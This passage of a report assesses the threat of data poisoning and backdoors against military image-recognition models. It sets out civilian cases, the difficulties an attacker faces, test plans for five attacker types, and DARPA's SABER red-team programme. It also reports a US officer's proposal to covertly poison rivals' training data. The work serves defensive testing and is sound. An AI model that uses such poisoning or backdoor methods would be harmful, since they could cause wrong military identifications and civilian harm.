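Dividing the data by source makes the voting method more useful for battlefield video. If all of a contributor's footage goes into the same part, the bound applies to the number of contributors instead of the number of images, and an insider who uploads thousands of altered frames can still change only one vote.

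## How likely such an attack is, and what testers should assume

Published assessments of this threat disagree, and neither side's evidence quite fits the question. The warnings rely on civilian cases and laboratory research, while the main sceptical study tested evasion instead of poisoning.

### Warnings without a military case

Hershkovitz writes in the April 2026 INSS memorandum that data poisoning is a practical method and "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The memorandum presents four main cases.

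| Case | What happened | Who did it | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users fed abuse to Microsoft's chatbot, which was repeating it within 16 hours | Real attackers | Text |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter articles and pictures that developers later download | Researchers | Public web data |
| Pravda network, to 2025 | A Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites got over 1,900 links into Wikipedia | Real attackers | Text |
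| Warfarin, 2018 | Altered data made a model change the recommended dose of a blood thinner for 75% of patients | Researchers | Medical records |

None of the four examples involves military imagery, and two are research demonstrations. The Pravda network comes closest to a state campaign. But the memorandum's main evidence that the network affected AI models is that chatbots gave no warning about its content. A chatbot that looks up web pages could repeat that content without having been trained on it.

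The memorandum's chapter on military systems warns of missed enemy forces and friendly fire but describes no incident. It also suggests that a poisoned satellite classifier could run unchecked for months, because neither people nor other sensors can verify its output. This claim is too strong for objects on the ground, which analysts can often check with a drone or another satellite.

The chapter cites an article by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, so the two warnings are not independent. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025), Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. He expects them to try the same, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. He does not name any of these datasets or cite a past attack.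 He claims only that corrupted data may make misidentification statistically more likely.

Conti and at least one other American officer have proposed attacks on machine learning. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a Marine Corps master's thesis, Strom (2021) urged the United States to invest in military uses of such attacks. These are personal views, not policy, but they make it plausible that other armed forces are considering the idea too.

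### A sceptical study of evasion

In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

In their main field test, a drone filmed a Jeep in the high desert from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers knew everything about the detectors and computed patches to fool them. The patches cut detection almost to zero when added digitally, but printed patches attached to the Jeep stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers expect that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against aircraft at realistic distances. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that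 the original results were cherry-picked.

For poisoning, this evidence mainly concerns the fourth premise, that the attacker can show the trigger to the sensor. It matters less for backdoors with large, simple triggers, and not at all for plain mislabelling. The study did not cover decoys or attacks through a computer network.

Later statements have not settled the matter. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software acquisition chief, told a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", but Breaking Defense's article on her remarks, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, does not mention an inspection behind that opinion. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, an outline of its testing programme, that nobody has practically demonstrated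 such attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argued in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy.

### The attacker's difficulties

Somebody who posts altered pictures of vehicles usually cannot know whether a developer will collect them, what labels they will get or what model will learn from them. Not knowing the model may matter less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that was normally right 73% of the time. They cut its accuracy to 8% with full knowledge of the model, and to 18% without knowing its design or training data. However, the attackers and the classifier's developer drew on the same public collection of simple pictures, and the attack was evasion, which alters the images given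 to a model that is already trained. A poisoner must also get altered images into the training dataset.

Widely shared datasets ease that problem, because the attacker does not have to guess which company will use them. But the datasets that outsiders can most easily alter are large general ones, and the most useful military ones restrict access. An insider has access to the right data from the start. Conti's Lieber Institute article rates a compromised engineer on the other side as the surest route, though also the hardest and riskiest. An intelligence service with such a source might prefer to use it to steal plans or the model itself.

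Outsiders also get little feedback, because they cannot normally see whether the poisoned images entered the training set or whether the model learned anything from them. An attacker who obtained a leaked model, or extracted one from a drone that came down behind their lines, could show it marked vehicles and see whether the backdoor worked. By then, however, the other side might have retrained the model.

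Hershkovitz emphasises the advantage to an adversary of planting a dormant fault long before a crisis. But the delay can also hinder the attacker, because a trigger chosen in peacetime has to suit the vehicles, cameras and models in use when the crisis comes.

Retraining can also remove the effect once the defender understands it. In a simulated radar test, Zhang and colleagues gave vehicles the bright echoes of corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that return a strong signal. The echoes cut a detector's score from 57 to 32, but retraining raised it to 56. The researchers estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. The time it takes to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often people check the model's output. Retraining is a weaker remedy for poisoning if the developer keeps the poisoned images.

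The strongest reason to doubt that an adversary would poison training data may be that simpler methods are available. Decoys, camouflage and jamming can work on the day an army uses them, and they can deceive people as well as models. In an audio test by Zhang and colleagues, a crude method beat a sophisticated one. A system that normally identified 82% of speakers correctly still identified 70% under a carefully computed attack, but only 32% when the researchers simply lowered the recordings' sampling rate. But an adversary can use both kinds of method. Conti suggests pairing corrupted data with decoys, and little would be lost if posting a few hundred pictures had no effect.

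An attempted attack is much more likely than a successful one, because success requires all five premises to hold. If, for illustration, each premise has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would have a 47% chance of at least one success, but attempts against the same dataset are not independent, since one good check could stop them all. An insider who has already satisfied the first two premises, access and survival through selection and labelling, would succeed 12.5% of the time.

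Attempts are therefore probably much more likely than successes. Damage from false labels is also more likely than a hidden backdoor that an outsider can activate at will. TNO's patch produced weak results, which supports this judgement.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

None of these assessments cites a confirmed case of an adversary poisoning the images used to train a military model. The real attacks in the NIST taxonomy affected other kinds of systems, and no public source shows that the submissions Russia used to flood Ukraine's early reporting chatbot were used to train a model.

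How much this silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real attack would be to become public. If p is the probability of an attack before considering the silence, and d is the probability that the public would have heard of it, the probability given that nobody has reported one is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If the public would hear of 80% of attacks, the absence of public reports lowers the probability to 2.2%. If the public would hear of only 5%, the absence of reports lowers it to 9.5%.

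For military models, d is probably low, because backdoors and deliberate false labels are both hard to recognise. An army that did find an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and the attacker would have no reason to announce it. Even so, the absence of public reports is not evidence that attacks are happening.

Poor measurement lowers d further. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in 2024 the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. They add that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed. A few extra errors would be hard to notice when the usual error rate is that high or is unknown.

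### Five attackers for a test plan

Test planners can start from what different attackers could change, then find out how much damage each could do, without settling how likely an attack is. The table covers five attackers.

| Attacker | Assumed access | What to simulate | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only post images | Pixels, but not labels or selection | Altered images in a sealed copy of the feed from which developers collect | Share that reaches the training set, and the change in the model's errors |
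| Someone who controls the scene | Objects in front of the camera | Decoys and marked vehicles on a test range, filmed and labelled in the usual way | Share of decoys labelled as real, and the model's errors by distance, angle and sensor |
| Vetted contributor | Files uploaded from a genuine account | Altered clips mixed with a unit's ordinary footage | Number accepted before anyone objects, and the time needed to trace and remove them |
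| Labeller | Labels on assigned images | A low rate of false labels on one vehicle type | False labels left after review, and errors on that type and its subgroups |
| Supplier | A whole dataset or pretrained model | A mixture of clean and poisoned products, with the inspectors unaware which is which | Poisoned products found, false alarms, and attack success rate after fine-tuning |

For an outside attacker, the share of altered images that survives selection matters as much as their effect on the model. If testers release 1,000 altered pictures and the developers keep 8%, as Abedin and colleagues did with their Twitter images, the model should learn from 80 altered pictures, not 1,000. In many laboratory experiments, researchers put poisoned images straight into the training set and so assume that the images would survive selection.

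Scene tests need real objects. The RAND attack would have looked almost perfect if tested with a patch pasted into a digital image, but the printed patch failed at a modest height. Tests should include the finished system's cameras and continue until annotators have labelled the footage, because their labels determine whether a decoy harms the model.

A vetted contributor will pass most provenance checks, so this test mainly covers how well the developers can limit one contributor's influence and recover from it. Testers could record whether a cap on contributions takes effect, then ask the developers to remove everything from that account and retrain. To test the labeller case, the exercise leader could secretly tell one annotator to mark every tenth ambiguous hostile tank as friendly. Testers should score those tanks separately, using labels they have established independently.

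The supplier test should allow for inspectors missing a backdoor, since no inspection can prove a model clean. Testers could measure how long developers take to replace the product with another supplier's, as well as how many backdoors inspectors find. Changing supplier may achieve little if every available replacement is built from the same pretrained model.

All five tests need a control. Testers should train some models with the altered data and some without it, and compare them on the same images. It is better to train several of each, because training involves random choices and even two clean models will differ. Without this comparison, testers could mistake ordinary errors for a successful backdoor. They could have made this mistake in TNO's experiment by looking only at the raw success rates.

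The number of trials also limits what a good result means. If a marked vehicle produces no error in n independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

3 / n

Testers need 300 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%. Three hundred neighbouring frames from one video would be much weaker evidence. The result also applies only to the markings that testers tried, in conditions like those of the test.

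It makes sense for planners to assume at first that the simulated attacker has full knowledge of the model and data. If the attack fails, an attacker with less information is unlikely to do better with the same method. If it succeeds, testers can remove one piece of information at a time to find out which are worth keeping secret.

Tests should also include the people who use the model. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable outputs, and advises those responsible for a mission to assume that some poisoning will occur. Testers could count how many wrong identifications the analysts accept, and how many correct ones they reject after a warning that the model may be poisoned. The second number matters because an attacker could benefit just from making analysts suspect the model.

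### What SABER and official guidance ask for

DARPA's SABER programme aims to test fielded AI systems against attackers who start with little access. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability existed to assess deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities, according to DARPA.

In its call for proposals, DARPA (2025) planned two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In one exercise, a red team (testers who play the enemy) tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make autonomous drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The red team receives no passwords or model parameters in advance, and nobody installs a sensor backdoor for it, but it may attack the whole development process, including a working pipeline for retraining the model.

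Because of that pipeline, the test may include poisoning. One example in the call is breaking into a store of training data and altering it so that a model does worse in a particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. The red team may also use cyber means to extract a model from a system, which would give it the kind of knowledge an enemy might gain from a captured drone. According to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA will give the red team different amounts of information to examine how access changes the result.

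DARPA scores an attack by its damage, speed and cost:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θ values are the weights of the three factors. If all three weights are one third, a slow poisoning attack with P = 0.4, T = 0.9 and C = 0.5 scores 1.67. A printed patch that does less damage but is quick and cheap, with P = 0.6, T = 0.1 and C = 0.2, scores 3.33. This result is consistent with the objection that poisoning is rarely the easiest method. The ranking could reverse if damage were weighted more heavily, as might suit an attacker preparing years ahead.

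*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the programme's 24-month schedule started then, the second exercise would end in late 2027.

The Pentagon has also issued general test guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and another Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems. Hershkovitz says current NIST and Pentagon guidance emphasises red-teaming, careful vetting of outside models and datasets, and independent testing of critical systems. The allied guidance led by the NSA focuses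 on data custody.

Advice for the US Air Force is more specific about backdoors. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), experts recommend that testers use a simulated backdoor attack to make a model fail, then check that the software monitoring the model detects the failure. The experts also expect the Air Force to depend on cyber defences that keep attackers out of training and test data. Such defences would help against intruders, but not against someone who posts pictures for developers to collect or places a decoy where a drone will photograph it.

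The Pentagon has fewer people to carry out such tests than before. Kane and Chaudhry report that it cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A newer board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry are concerned mainly with generative AI, but they also want independent testers to compare target-recognition systems with human analysts on classified operational data. The Pentagon currently relies on vendors to assess their own products, they write, so a dishonest supplier would be inspecting its own model.
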